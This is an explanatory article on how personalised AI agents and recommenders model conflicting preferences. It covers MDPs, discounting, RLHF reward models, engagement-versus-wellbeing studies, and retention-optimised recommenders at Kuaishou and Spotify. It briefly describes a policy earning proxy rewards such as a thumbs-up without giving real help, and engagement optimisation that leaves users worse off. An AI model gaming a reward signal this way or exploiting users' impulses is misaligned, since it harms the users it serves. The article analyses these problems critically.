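# How personalised AI agents model changing and conflicting preferences, and what long-term optimisation can cost their users

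## Rewards, returns and preferences in a personalised agent

A personalised AI agent is a program that uses what it has recorded about a person to choose what to do for them. Examples include social media feeds, music and film recommenders, and AI assistants with memory. Developers train many of them with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. Whether a larger total is better for the person depends on what the numbers measure and over how long.

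*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better for health reasons and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food.

Alice may have changed her mind, so the old instruction no longer reflects what she wants. Or she may still want to be healthy and also want a burger tonight, and the assistant can satisfy only one of these sincere wishes. Her message could be identical in both cases. The outcome will not settle the question soon either, because the burger pleases her within the hour, while any effect of the habit on her health shows up months later, mixed with the effects of everything else she ate and did. Carroll and colleagues compare the problem to weighing different people's wishes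 against each other, with the complication that the assistant's own actions can change what Alice will want.

### The decision process

The standard mathematical description of such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes it as a loop. At each step, the agent receives a state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a single number as its reward, along with a new state.

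For Alice's assistant, the state might consist of the time of day, her standing instruction, her past orders and her latest message. The actions might be to place the order, refuse, remind her of what she asked for in the spring, or ask whether she still means it. A transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, such as the probability that Alice cooks dinner after a refusal, or that she opens another app. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), assigns a number to that step. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, written π, and training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward.

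"Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. This condition is hard to meet in personalisation. If Alice's instruction is no longer in the assistant's memory, her fast-food order looks like anyone else's, and no policy can treat it differently.

Designers also have to decide what earns a reward. Sutton and Barto warn in their chapter that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning. If it is also rewarded for capturing pieces, it may find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. A thumbs-up from Alice is like a captured piece, because it often accompanies good help but a policy can get one without providing any.

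### Return, discounting and horizon

What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of its rewards over time. When the interaction has no natural end, as with an assistant that someone may use for years, the usual practice is to count later rewards for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. A reward that arrives ten steps after the next one has the weight γ¹⁰, which varies enormously with γ:

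γ = 0.5: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

γ = 0.95: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6

Changing the discount factor γ can reverse a decision. Suppose the assistant gets a reward of 1 immediately if it orders the burger, and a reward of 2 ten steps later if it refuses, when Alice sees a better blood test. At γ = 0.5, refusing is worth about 0.002, so the best policy is to order the burger. At γ = 0.95, it is worth about 1.2, so the best policy is to refuse.

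The example works only because somebody records the blood test and turns it into a reward. If all the rewards come from ratings that Alice gives right after each request, a higher γ makes the assistant give more weight to her later ratings, but the blood test is still not included in the sum.

The horizon is the number of steps ahead the agent considers. In some models it is a hard limit, so the agent adds up rewards over H steps and ignores the rest. Discounting instead gives later rewards gradually less weight. A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which gives 2 steps for γ = 0.5 and 20 for γ = 0.95. A step has no fixed length, so 20 steps take minutes in a feed that counts each post as a step but may take a month for an assistant that counts each errand as one.

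Looking further ahead can help an agent serve its user. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers a web agent that does not know which aeroplane seat its user likes. Answering the agent's question takes effort valued at 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking never asks, because asking would produce a net loss of 0.10. Over four bookings, however, the answer is worth 0.20, which is more than the effort of answering once. In a benchmark built from artificial user profiles, with a horizon of 20 tasks, 34.4% of the missing preferences that were worth learning within the question budget were worth asking about only when future tasks were counted. A method that valued questions by the current task acquired 5.1% of those preferences, and one that counted future tasks acquired 80.3%.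 The longer horizon helps the user here because the agent is adding up the user's own gains and effort, but it is not guaranteed to help when the agent maximises other rewards.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

The designers of a recommender can set the reward by hand, and they generally equate it with engagement, such as clicks, as Carroll and colleagues observe. Clicks are little help in telling a good explanation of a diagnosis from a bad one, so developers of AI assistants usually learn the reward from human judgements. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then use many such choices to fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores answer y for prompt x.

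The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It puts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred to B is one half. It rises to about 0.73 if A scores one point more than B, and to about 0.95 if A leads by three points. Only the difference matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 12 and 11. Fitting the model means adjusting r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A training program does this by minimising −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), averaged over all the comparisons.

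If Alice prefers the refusal on half the occasions and the burger on the other half, and the input x contains nothing that distinguishes those occasions, the two answers end up with equal scores. A person who did not care either way would produce the same scores, so the reward no longer reflects Alice's strong and opposed wishes.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons in 2017 to train simulated robots and game-playing agents, and Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach in 2022 to language models that follow instructions. Developers start with a language model that already writes passable answers, collect comparisons of its outputs, and fit r to them. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, now the policy π, so as to maximise

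expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of the model's answers has moved from that of the starting model π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, training can drift towards odd answers that score well only because nobody compared similar answers.

RLHF usually treats each prompt and answer as a complete episode with one reward, so its horizon ends with the response and excludes whatever the user later does with it. Denton, Davani and colleagues (*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, 2026) criticise current methods for treating what users prefer in the moment as a reliable proxy for what will benefit them over time. Some training methods have longer horizons. CollabLLM, which Wang and colleagues discuss, estimates an answer's reward by simulating how the conversation might continue,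 but its horizon still ends with the conversation.

### Four things that go by the name of satisfaction

Companies and researchers may use "user satisfaction" to mean any of four quantities, which differ in who can observe them and how soon.

| Quantity | What it is | In Alice's case | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Observable use of the system: clicks, watch time, session length, messages sent | She orders the burger in three taps | The operator, immediately |
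| Retention | Whether and how soon she comes back after a session ends | She opens the app again on Thursday | The operator, after days or weeks |
| Experience | How the interaction is for her while it happens, by her own evaluation at that moment | Pleasure at the burger, or irritation at a refusal | Alice; others mainly through what she reports |
| Lasting benefit | What the interaction does for her life afterwards, judged by later reflection or by measured outcomes | Her health, and whether she is glad of the order next spring | Alice in retrospect, or a doctor or researcher who follows her over time |

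An operator can log every user's engagement and retention without asking them anything. Sustained engagement typically brings a platform more growth and revenue than short-term interactions do, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a study of recommender systems. The operator therefore has a commercial reason to keep users coming back, whether or not they benefit.

Engagement does not reliably predict even retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) studied people who had used a service on at most one day a week for two weeks. Only about 4% of them used it on at least three days a week over the next two weeks. Several shallow engagement signals changed sign as predictors of this increase once the analysis controlled for how much content each person had seen, but saving an item remained a positive predictor. Return visits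 are also hard to train on because they are rare, delayed and only partly due to any one recommendation.

Inferring lasting benefit from retention is even less reliable. People return to a service because it helps them, out of habit, or because their friends are on it, and the logs record these returns identically. Denton and colleagues describe how recommender developers learned that clicks, views and likes often diverge from users' longer-term interests, and turned to "long-term value" instead. Most then measured that value by retention or continued engagement, which can leave problems such as addiction unaddressed or make them worse.

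Ratings and comparisons come closer to experience, since they at least record somebody's judgement. In RLHF, though, the judgement often comes from a paid rater who will never use the answer. People can also have a good experience while losing something valuable. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who worked with AI, in which the specialists became more productive early on but their expertise gradually eroded. A rating at the end of each task would have been a poor way to detect that erosion.

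Lasting benefit is the hardest of the four to turn into a reward. Diary studies and panels that follow the same people for months are difficult to run at the scale of a training set. Many things besides the AI system affect participants' lives, so researchers struggle to trace a change to any particular behaviour of the model, and the findings generally arrive after the developer has finished building it. Later reflection is also imperfect evidence, because the system may have helped to change the person reflecting.

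### From feeds to assistants that act

Much of the research on these problems developed around recommenders, which choose what to show next. A bad choice wastes a few seconds of the user's time, though a feed involves a great many choices. AI assistants can take a wider range of actions and, increasingly, remember information from one task to the next. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that books a user's conference travel in March, orders office supplies in April and reserves a team dinner in May. Throughout, it needs to know that this user avoids overnight flights, keeps hotels under a set price and wants vegetarian options.

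OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are a current example. The user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone. The dot then works in the background and contacts the user when it needs attention or more detail (Fried, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, 2026). On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Depending on which accounts the user connects, a dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). It can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that Dots "learn what matters to you". In one of its examples, a dot notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

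Alice could give such an assistant both of her instructions by setting a boundary against fast food in the spring, then asking for the burger on a Friday night and approving the purchase. If the product lets the approval override the boundary, it puts her current hunger ahead of her earlier worry about her health. If it enforces the boundary, it acts on that worry even though she may since have had good reason to stop worrying.

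## Why behaviour is a poor guide to what one person wants

Most systems that learn from people treat a choice as evidence of what the chooser wants. Economists call this assumption revealed preference. It implies that if Alice approves the burger on Friday night when she could have had a salad, she must prefer the burger. Recommenders apply the same reasoning to clicks and time spent, so they count a person who stays for an hour as more satisfied than one who leaves after ten minutes.

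Inferring what a person wants from their choices works if those choices all follow from one consistent set of preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how the inference fails with the example of a guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips at a party. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

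Feeds may be more prone than parties to mistaking behaviour for preference. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), behavioural signals come disproportionately from quick emotional reactions, especially where people produce many signals. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness, and not about advertising revenue, harms them because it misreads their behaviour.

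### A session with two minds

In their model, a user sees items one after another, such as posts or videos, and two processes decide whether she continues. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of her. System 2 looks ahead and compares the app with other uses of her time. Kleinberg and colleagues count system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, so "utility" here means utility as she judges it on reflection. Four quantities determine how a session goes:

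- v is the average value of an item to her while she still wants to be there.
- W is what she would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that she still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item triggers an impulse to take the next one.

A session has two phases. In the first, she wants to be there, and for each item she gains v and gives up W. She consumes one item, and with probability q the phase starts again, so the expected number of items in this phase is L = 1 + qL, which gives L = 1/(1 − q). Her expected gain from the phase is (v − W)/(1 − q).

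The second phase begins once she has had enough. If the last item triggered the impulse, she takes another before she has considered leaving, and this continues until an item fails to trigger it. The expected number of extra items, M, satisfies M = p(1 + M), so M = p/(1 − p). These items give her nothing and each still costs her W. Adding the two phases together:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

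expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking the second phase into account. If the expected utility is negative, the user does not open it.

Suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and that the platform can change only p.

| Moreishness p | Expected items per session | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
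| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0, because she no longer visits |

The user's engagement doubles while her utility falls to zero, so an operator who sees only session lengths would think the product was improving until the day she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value of p that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. They connect this result to a familiar pattern in which someone who announces that they are deleting their account was one of the platform's heaviest users.

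### When longer sessions are better sessions

Suppose an operator changes the feed and average sessions grow from 5 items to 9. If p has risen from 0 to 0.8, the user's utility has fallen from 5 to 1. But if p is still 0 and q has risen from 0.8 to 8/9, because the new items hold her interest for longer, her utility has risen from 5 to 9. Average session length is the same in both cases, so a larger experiment would measure the increase more precisely without showing which change had happened.

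Session length can also stay the same when the content improves. With p = 0 and q = 0.8, raising the value of each item from 2 to 3 doubles her utility from 5 to 10, but she still consumes 5 items. Longer sessions can even leave her worse off when impulse plays no part. Items with v = 1.4 and q = 0.9 produce sessions of 10 items and a utility of 4, which is worse for her than 5 items worth 2 each. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They prove that, in their model, if the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than the best content available, it is either more moreish, or has a longer span and a lower value per item.

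In the same theory, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. For instance, if every item is worth 2 and p never exceeds 0.05, the user loses at most about 0.11 per session.

But content that triggers impulses is often also more enjoyable. Suppose v = 2 + p, with W and q as before. As p rises from 0 to about 0.55, utility climbs from 5 to about 6.5, so removing everything tempting would make the user worse off. Beyond that point utility falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9. Session length increases throughout, from 5 items to more than 14.

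The right design therefore depends on the feed's content. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder to take a break, which has no value to her and doesn't tempt her to continue, and that the reminders leave her interest in the other items unchanged. If p was 0.8, the reminders lower it to 0.72 and lower v to 1.8, and her utility rises from 1 to about 1.4. If p was already 0, the reminders only take the place of items she values, and her utility falls from 5 to 4.

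To tell these situations apart, the operator needs information from outside the log. It could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. In the model, if p is greater than q, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, and if q is greater than p, it eventually rises. The operator could also ask how much people had meant to watch. A user who meant to watch 5 items and watches 9 on average has an excess of 4, which corresponds to p = 0.8.

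### Steering a feed by refusing it

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who, besides taking or leaving the feed, can try to train the algorithm by turning down some of its recommendations. For example, someone opens a music service at work wanting calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She decides deliberately whether to accept a recommendation, but impulse determines how long she then listens. She listens to the singer for longer, so playing the singer suits an algorithm that maximises listening time.

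Let r(a) be her reward from accepting the singer and r(b) her larger reward from accepting calm music. Many other listeners really do prefer the singer, so the algorithm starts there. If she refuses, she gives up r(a) now, but the algorithm learns what kind of listener she is and switches to calm music, because a song she refuses earns no listening time. With γ as her own discount factor, the two strategies are worth:

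always accept the singer: r(a)/(1 − γ)

refuse once, then get calm music: γr(b)/(1 − γ)

Refusing is better when γ is greater than r(a)/r(b). Equivalently, the listener's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), must be longer than r(b)/[r(b) − r(a)] steps, a threshold Shirali calls the burden of alignment. If calm music is worth 1 and the singer 0.5, the burden is 2 steps. If the singer is worth 0.9, it is 10 steps, because each later improvement is small and she needs many of them to make up for what she lost by refusing. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm continues as if she had wanted the singer all along.

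Now add a "not interested" button that takes a little effort, c, and gives her nothing directly. It shortens the critical horizon because refusal is no longer her only way to send the message. She can press the button and still accept the singer some of the time, provided she does so rarely enough that the singer brings in less listening time than calm music would. If calm music holds her for a fraction k as long as the singer does, she can accept the singer just under a fraction k of the time. Sending the message then costs her about (1 − k)r(a) + c instead of the whole of r(a), and the critical horizon becomes

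[r(b) − k·r(a) + c] / [r(b) − r(a)]

With r(b) = 1, r(a) = 0.9, k = 0.5 and c = 0.05, it drops from 10 steps to 6.

Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, which makes the signal easier to read than it would be in practice. Feedback controls on real platforms do seem to carry information. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a summary of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report that people often make little use of these controls, but that when they do, the results agree well with surveys and quality measures.

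### Simulated users with habits

Both models leave out habit, although what someone does today can change how strongly they feel drawn to do it tomorrow. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, built simulated users that acquire habits through reinforcement learning. Each user estimates the value of an action in two ways. The habitual estimate depends on the rewards that the action has brought before, and the goal-directed estimate comes from planning with a learned model of the consequences. The user acts on a weighted average of them:

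Q = β·Q(goal-directed) + (1 − β)·Q(habitual)

A user with a low β acts mostly from habit. The simulated environment contains healthy activities, short and prolonged social media use, and harmful after-effects of overuse. A short visit can become a prolonged one, with a probability of 50% in one transition.

The baseline recommender is designed only to maximise engagement. The alternative combines two modules. One receives a reward of +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. The other receives +1 when the user avoids content and −1 for prolonged use. In the paired-training version, both modules learn from every interaction. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

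Under the baseline, users for whom most content was addictive generally chose short-term rewards too often. Those for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform, and few users settled into moderate use. Adding the second module produced more moderate use, but many users eventually left. Paired training made moderate use more stable and substantially reduced addictive behaviour, and the benefit persisted when the number of content options increased from 4 to 16.

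No people took part, and "addictive" describes a pattern of simulated choices, not a diagnosis. The researchers also made prolonged use harmful in the simulation and rewarded a second module for preventing it. A real operator would first have to find out which long sessions do harm. Otherwise, that module could drive away someone who was enjoying a good film.

### People who set limits on themselves

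Field experiments can test whether users are in conflict with themselves. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults with Android phones installed an app that logged their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app that took effect the next day. In most cases they could not override a limit immediately.

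Nobody paid participants to set limits on their use, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using those limits into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting feature for three weeks.

If minutes of use showed what people want, someone who spends two hours on Instagram would have no reason to pay for something that stops them after one. But setting a limit is also behaviour. The limit people set on Monday for Tuesday differs from how long they choose to spend when Tuesday comes, and an engagement log records only the time spent.

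A second randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less, as habit formation predicts.

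Participants without either intervention underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even after being reminded how much they had used the apps recently. The users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model predict their sessions correctly, so they quit as soon as the app stops being worthwhile. People who underestimate their use would quit later, so their continued visits are weaker evidence that they benefit.

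Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that people would use these apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than double the limits' measured effect of 22 minutes because, in the model, habit amplifies each lapse. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds. Even the measured effect may be larger than an ordinary limit feature would achieve, since the surveys guided participants through choosing their limits. The participants had also volunteered, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic.

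People differ widely from the average. In a later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. A recommender designed as if everyone were struggling with self-control would be wrong about many of them.

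People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of the benefit to consumers from individual platforms run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The same can happen in the worked example. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, unwanted items make up 31% of a session when p is about 0.69, and the user still comes out ahead by about 2.75. The comparison between the example and the study is loose because their models define excess use differently.

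The payments raised an overall index of well-being by a modest 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread), mainly because people could concentrate better. The brief reports no significant effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety, but the researchers measured these after people had reduced their use for six weeks at most.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

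Screen time shows how much people use a feed, but the conflict could also affect which items they engage with. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 806 users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

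Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so it raised engagement while selecting political tweets that people said they wanted less.

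Asking people what they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues reordered about twenty tweets for each person by stated preference. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but largely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. The audit also covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

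In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one news recommender for people's actual preferences and another for their ideal preferences. They trained the models on ratings from 898 people, who rated how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The main experiment had 6,488 new participants, and the researchers compared the two recommenders using the 2,504 whose recommendations differed.

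When the recommended article matched people's actual preferences, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% when it matched their ideal preferences. Readers of the "actual" articles also enjoyed them more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But readers of the "ideal" articles felt more strongly that reading had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and that they had spent their time well (4.26 against 3.87). Clicks therefore tracked how much people enjoyed reading, but were a worse guide to whether they felt the article had been worth their time. Since each participant read one article and answered straight away, the experiment does not show whether the benefit lasted.

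Engagement with toxic posts can also be a poor guide to what people want. In 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jesse McCrosky, Mateusz Stalinski and a co-author gave 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments from a random group for six weeks. That group spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, the co-author reports in ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025). In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts again. By this measure, some toxic posts made people worse off and others did not.

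In a two-month field test described by Northwestern University (2026), researchers compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological feed with a third that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. People using the third feed saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### The case for watching what people do

Platforms have good reasons to keep using behavioural data. Cunningham and colleagues report that users with chronological feeds spend substantially less time on a platform and return less often than users with engagement-based feeds, and that the difference lasts for months or years. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, those users' time on the platforms fell by 20% and 10% respectively over three months.

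If people decide deliberately whether to open an app, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume, return visits are better evidence of what they want than long sessions. But return visits are still weak evidence, including for recommenders trained on retention. The user with p = 0.8 keeps returning for a utility of 1, although the same items would give her 5 without the pull. A chronological feed is also a weak baseline for comparison, since in the 2020 experiment it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 70%.

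Another defence is that critics may mistake people's real tastes for weakness of will. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Tom Cunningham, who also led the workshop paper, writes that platforms have often asked users about nudity, bad language and partisan posts, and were disappointed to find many users fairly positive about them. If people both engage with something and say they like it, an operator who removes it for their own good needs a justification other than weakness of will.

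Survey answers are also scarce. A platform surveys a small fraction of users about a small fraction of items and has to predict the rest. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained roughly 4% of the variation. At that accuracy, a prediction is a weak guide to whether a particular person will value a particular post. However, a platform can survey users at random, whereas a small number of very active users produce much of the engagement data.

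People are often wrong about their own behaviour too. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students reported an average of 146 minutes of social media a day, but their phones logged 102. *Likes and impulsivity* found that 71% of participants overestimated their screen time and 17% underestimated it. The timing of the question may matter, because reported and logged social media use did not differ significantly among the 495 adolescents in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* when researchers asked just after a three-week tracking period.

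These errors concern how long people spent, which the operator can read from its own logs. Someone who misjudges an hour as ninety minutes may still know whether the time was worth it. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys to check what engagement means, even when there are too few answers to rank individual posts. The operator has some reason to trust its engagement data if changes that lengthen sessions also tend to raise reported satisfaction, but should give that data less weight if satisfaction falls.

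## Turning long-term satisfaction into a reward

Few people answer surveys, but a platform can see when every user comes back. Several companies have therefore trained recommenders to make people return sooner or more often, and their engineers often call the result an improvement in long-term satisfaction.

Training a system on whether users return is harder than training it on clicks. A user may watch a hundred videos on Monday and reopen the app on Tuesday, and no one can tell from the log which of those videos, if any, brought her back. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It requires working out how much each of many earlier actions contributed to a later result.

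### A recommender rewarded for quick returns

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou was among the first to train a recommender directly on return visits. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe its system, RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention), as a Markov decision process with these parts:

- A session starts when the user opens the app and ends when she leaves it.
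- A step is one request within the session, to which the recommender responds with six videos.
- The state includes her age, gender and location, statistics about her past behaviour, the videos from her last three requests with her reactions to them, and features of the videos available now.
- The action is a set of eight weights, each between 0 and 4.

Kuaishou already had models that predicted how a user would respond to each candidate video, such as how long she would watch it and whether she would like it, comment on it or follow its creator. RLUR scores each video by multiplying eight of these predictions by its eight weights and adding the results, then shows the six with the highest scores. It can therefore give a predicted comment more influence for one user than for another, or more at the start of a session than at the end. Choosing eight numbers is also much easier to learn than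 choosing among all the videos on the platform.

The main quantity RLUR tries to reduce is T, the time between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. Over a series of sessions, it minimises

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

Between sessions γ is 0.95, which worked better in the live system than the other values the team tried. Within a session it is 1. If every session contained 20 requests and each request counted as a discounted step, a gap five sessions later would be 100 steps away and have a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, so the agent would almost ignore it. Discounting only between sessions gives the same gap a weight of 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. Discounting every request would also let the agent lower its total by lengthening sessions, which would reduce the weight of the next gap without bringing anyone back sooner.

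### How one return visit trains many requests

RLUR assigns credit with a critic, a learned function that estimates the total discounted return time still to come after a given action in a given state. Suppose a user makes three requests, leaves, and comes back 12 hours later. Suppose also that the critic expects the gaps after that to add up to 200 hours, which is the discounted total for someone who stays away for 10 hours each time. Training then moves the critic's estimates towards these targets:

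third request: 12 + 0.95 × 200 = 202

second request: 0 + 1 × the estimate for the third request

first request: 0 + 1 × the estimate for the second request

At first, the 12 hours affect only the estimate for the third request. With repeated training, the change spreads to the estimates for the second request and then the first. Over many sessions, the critic learns which weights tend to precede short gaps for users in similar states, but not why this user opened the app on Tuesday. The policy shifts towards those weights.

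One number at the end of each session is not much to learn from, so the researchers added a second critic for immediate feedback. Its reward for each request is the watch time in seconds plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, with a bonus for unfamiliar states to encourage exploration. They kept the two critics separate so that the frequent immediate rewards would not interfere with the estimate of return time. The policy minimises predicted return time minus predicted immediate reward, with equal weights on the two. RLUR therefore rewards watch time as well as return visits, which Cai and colleagues justify on the grounds that immediate feedback and returning are correlated.

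Return times are also noisy, since holidays and news events affect when people open an app. To reduce the noise, RLUR compares each gap with a prediction for that session. A separate model estimates the probability p that the user will return within a threshold, set so that 60% of gaps are shorter. The predicted gap is (1 − p) times the threshold. If the threshold is 20 hours, the predicted gap is 2 hours for a user with p = 0.9 and 16 hours for a user with p = 0.2. If both return after 8 hours, their ratios of actual to predicted time are 4 and 0.5. RLUR uses these ratios, capped at 3, in place of hours, so the same 8 hours counts as a poor result for the first user and a good one for the second.

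Very active users come back quickly whatever they see, and they produce so much data that they could dominate training. The team therefore trained one policy for them and another for everyone else.

A return can take hours or days to arrive, and by then the policy has changed. The critic was therefore learning from an older policy's results, which made training unstable. The researchers added a correction meant to give less weight to examples that the current policy would be unlikely to produce.

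In a simulator built from public Kuaishou data, an existing method that searches for good ranking weights without modelling future sessions produced an average return time of 2.036 days. A basic version of RLUR that considered only the next gap reduced this to 2.001 days, and extending its horizon with γ = 0.9 reduced it to 1.961. The full system, with all the corrections, reached 1.892, so the corrections reduced return time more than the longer horizon did.

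Kuaishou then compared RLUR with the existing method on live users. The gains grew slowly for 80 days and sharply for the next 20. After day 100, users with RLUR opened the app 0.450% more often, and there were 0.2% more daily users. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher and seventh-day retention 0.063% higher. For someone who opens the app five times a day, 0.450% is about one extra visit every six weeks. That is small for one person, but Cai and colleagues note that even a 0.01% change in retention is statistically significant on a platform of this size.

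These figures don't measure whether people enjoyed the extra visits or were glad of them afterwards, and some of the increase may be habit. Because the objective rewards short gaps between visits, it can score someone who closes the app dissatisfied and reopens it ten minutes later above someone who finds what she wanted and doesn't return until the next day.

### Spotify's prediction of listening habits

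In the same year, Spotify's engineers predicted whether a listener would return to a particular podcast, rather than rewarding returns to the app. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) explain that one recommendation is a tiny part of someone's experience over 60 days, so its effect on total listening is very hard to detect. They prove this for a simplified case in which recommendations have no delayed effects. In that case, estimating a recommendation's value from everything the user later does, rather than from the immediate response, takes at least roughly N times as many users, where N is the total number of recommendations each user receives. At 50 a day for 60 days, that is about 3,000 times as many.

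Focusing on one podcast avoids most of this noise. For a podcast the listener has never tried, the value of recommending it is

P(she tries it if shown) × (1 + expected number of further days she listens to it)

The count of further days covers the 59 days after she tries a show. Suppose she has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would return to it on one further day. Its value is 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. If she has only a 5% chance of trying a history series but would return on nine further days, its value is 0.05 × (1 + 9) = 0.5. This recommender would therefore show her the history series, whereas one trained on immediate plays would show her the interview show.

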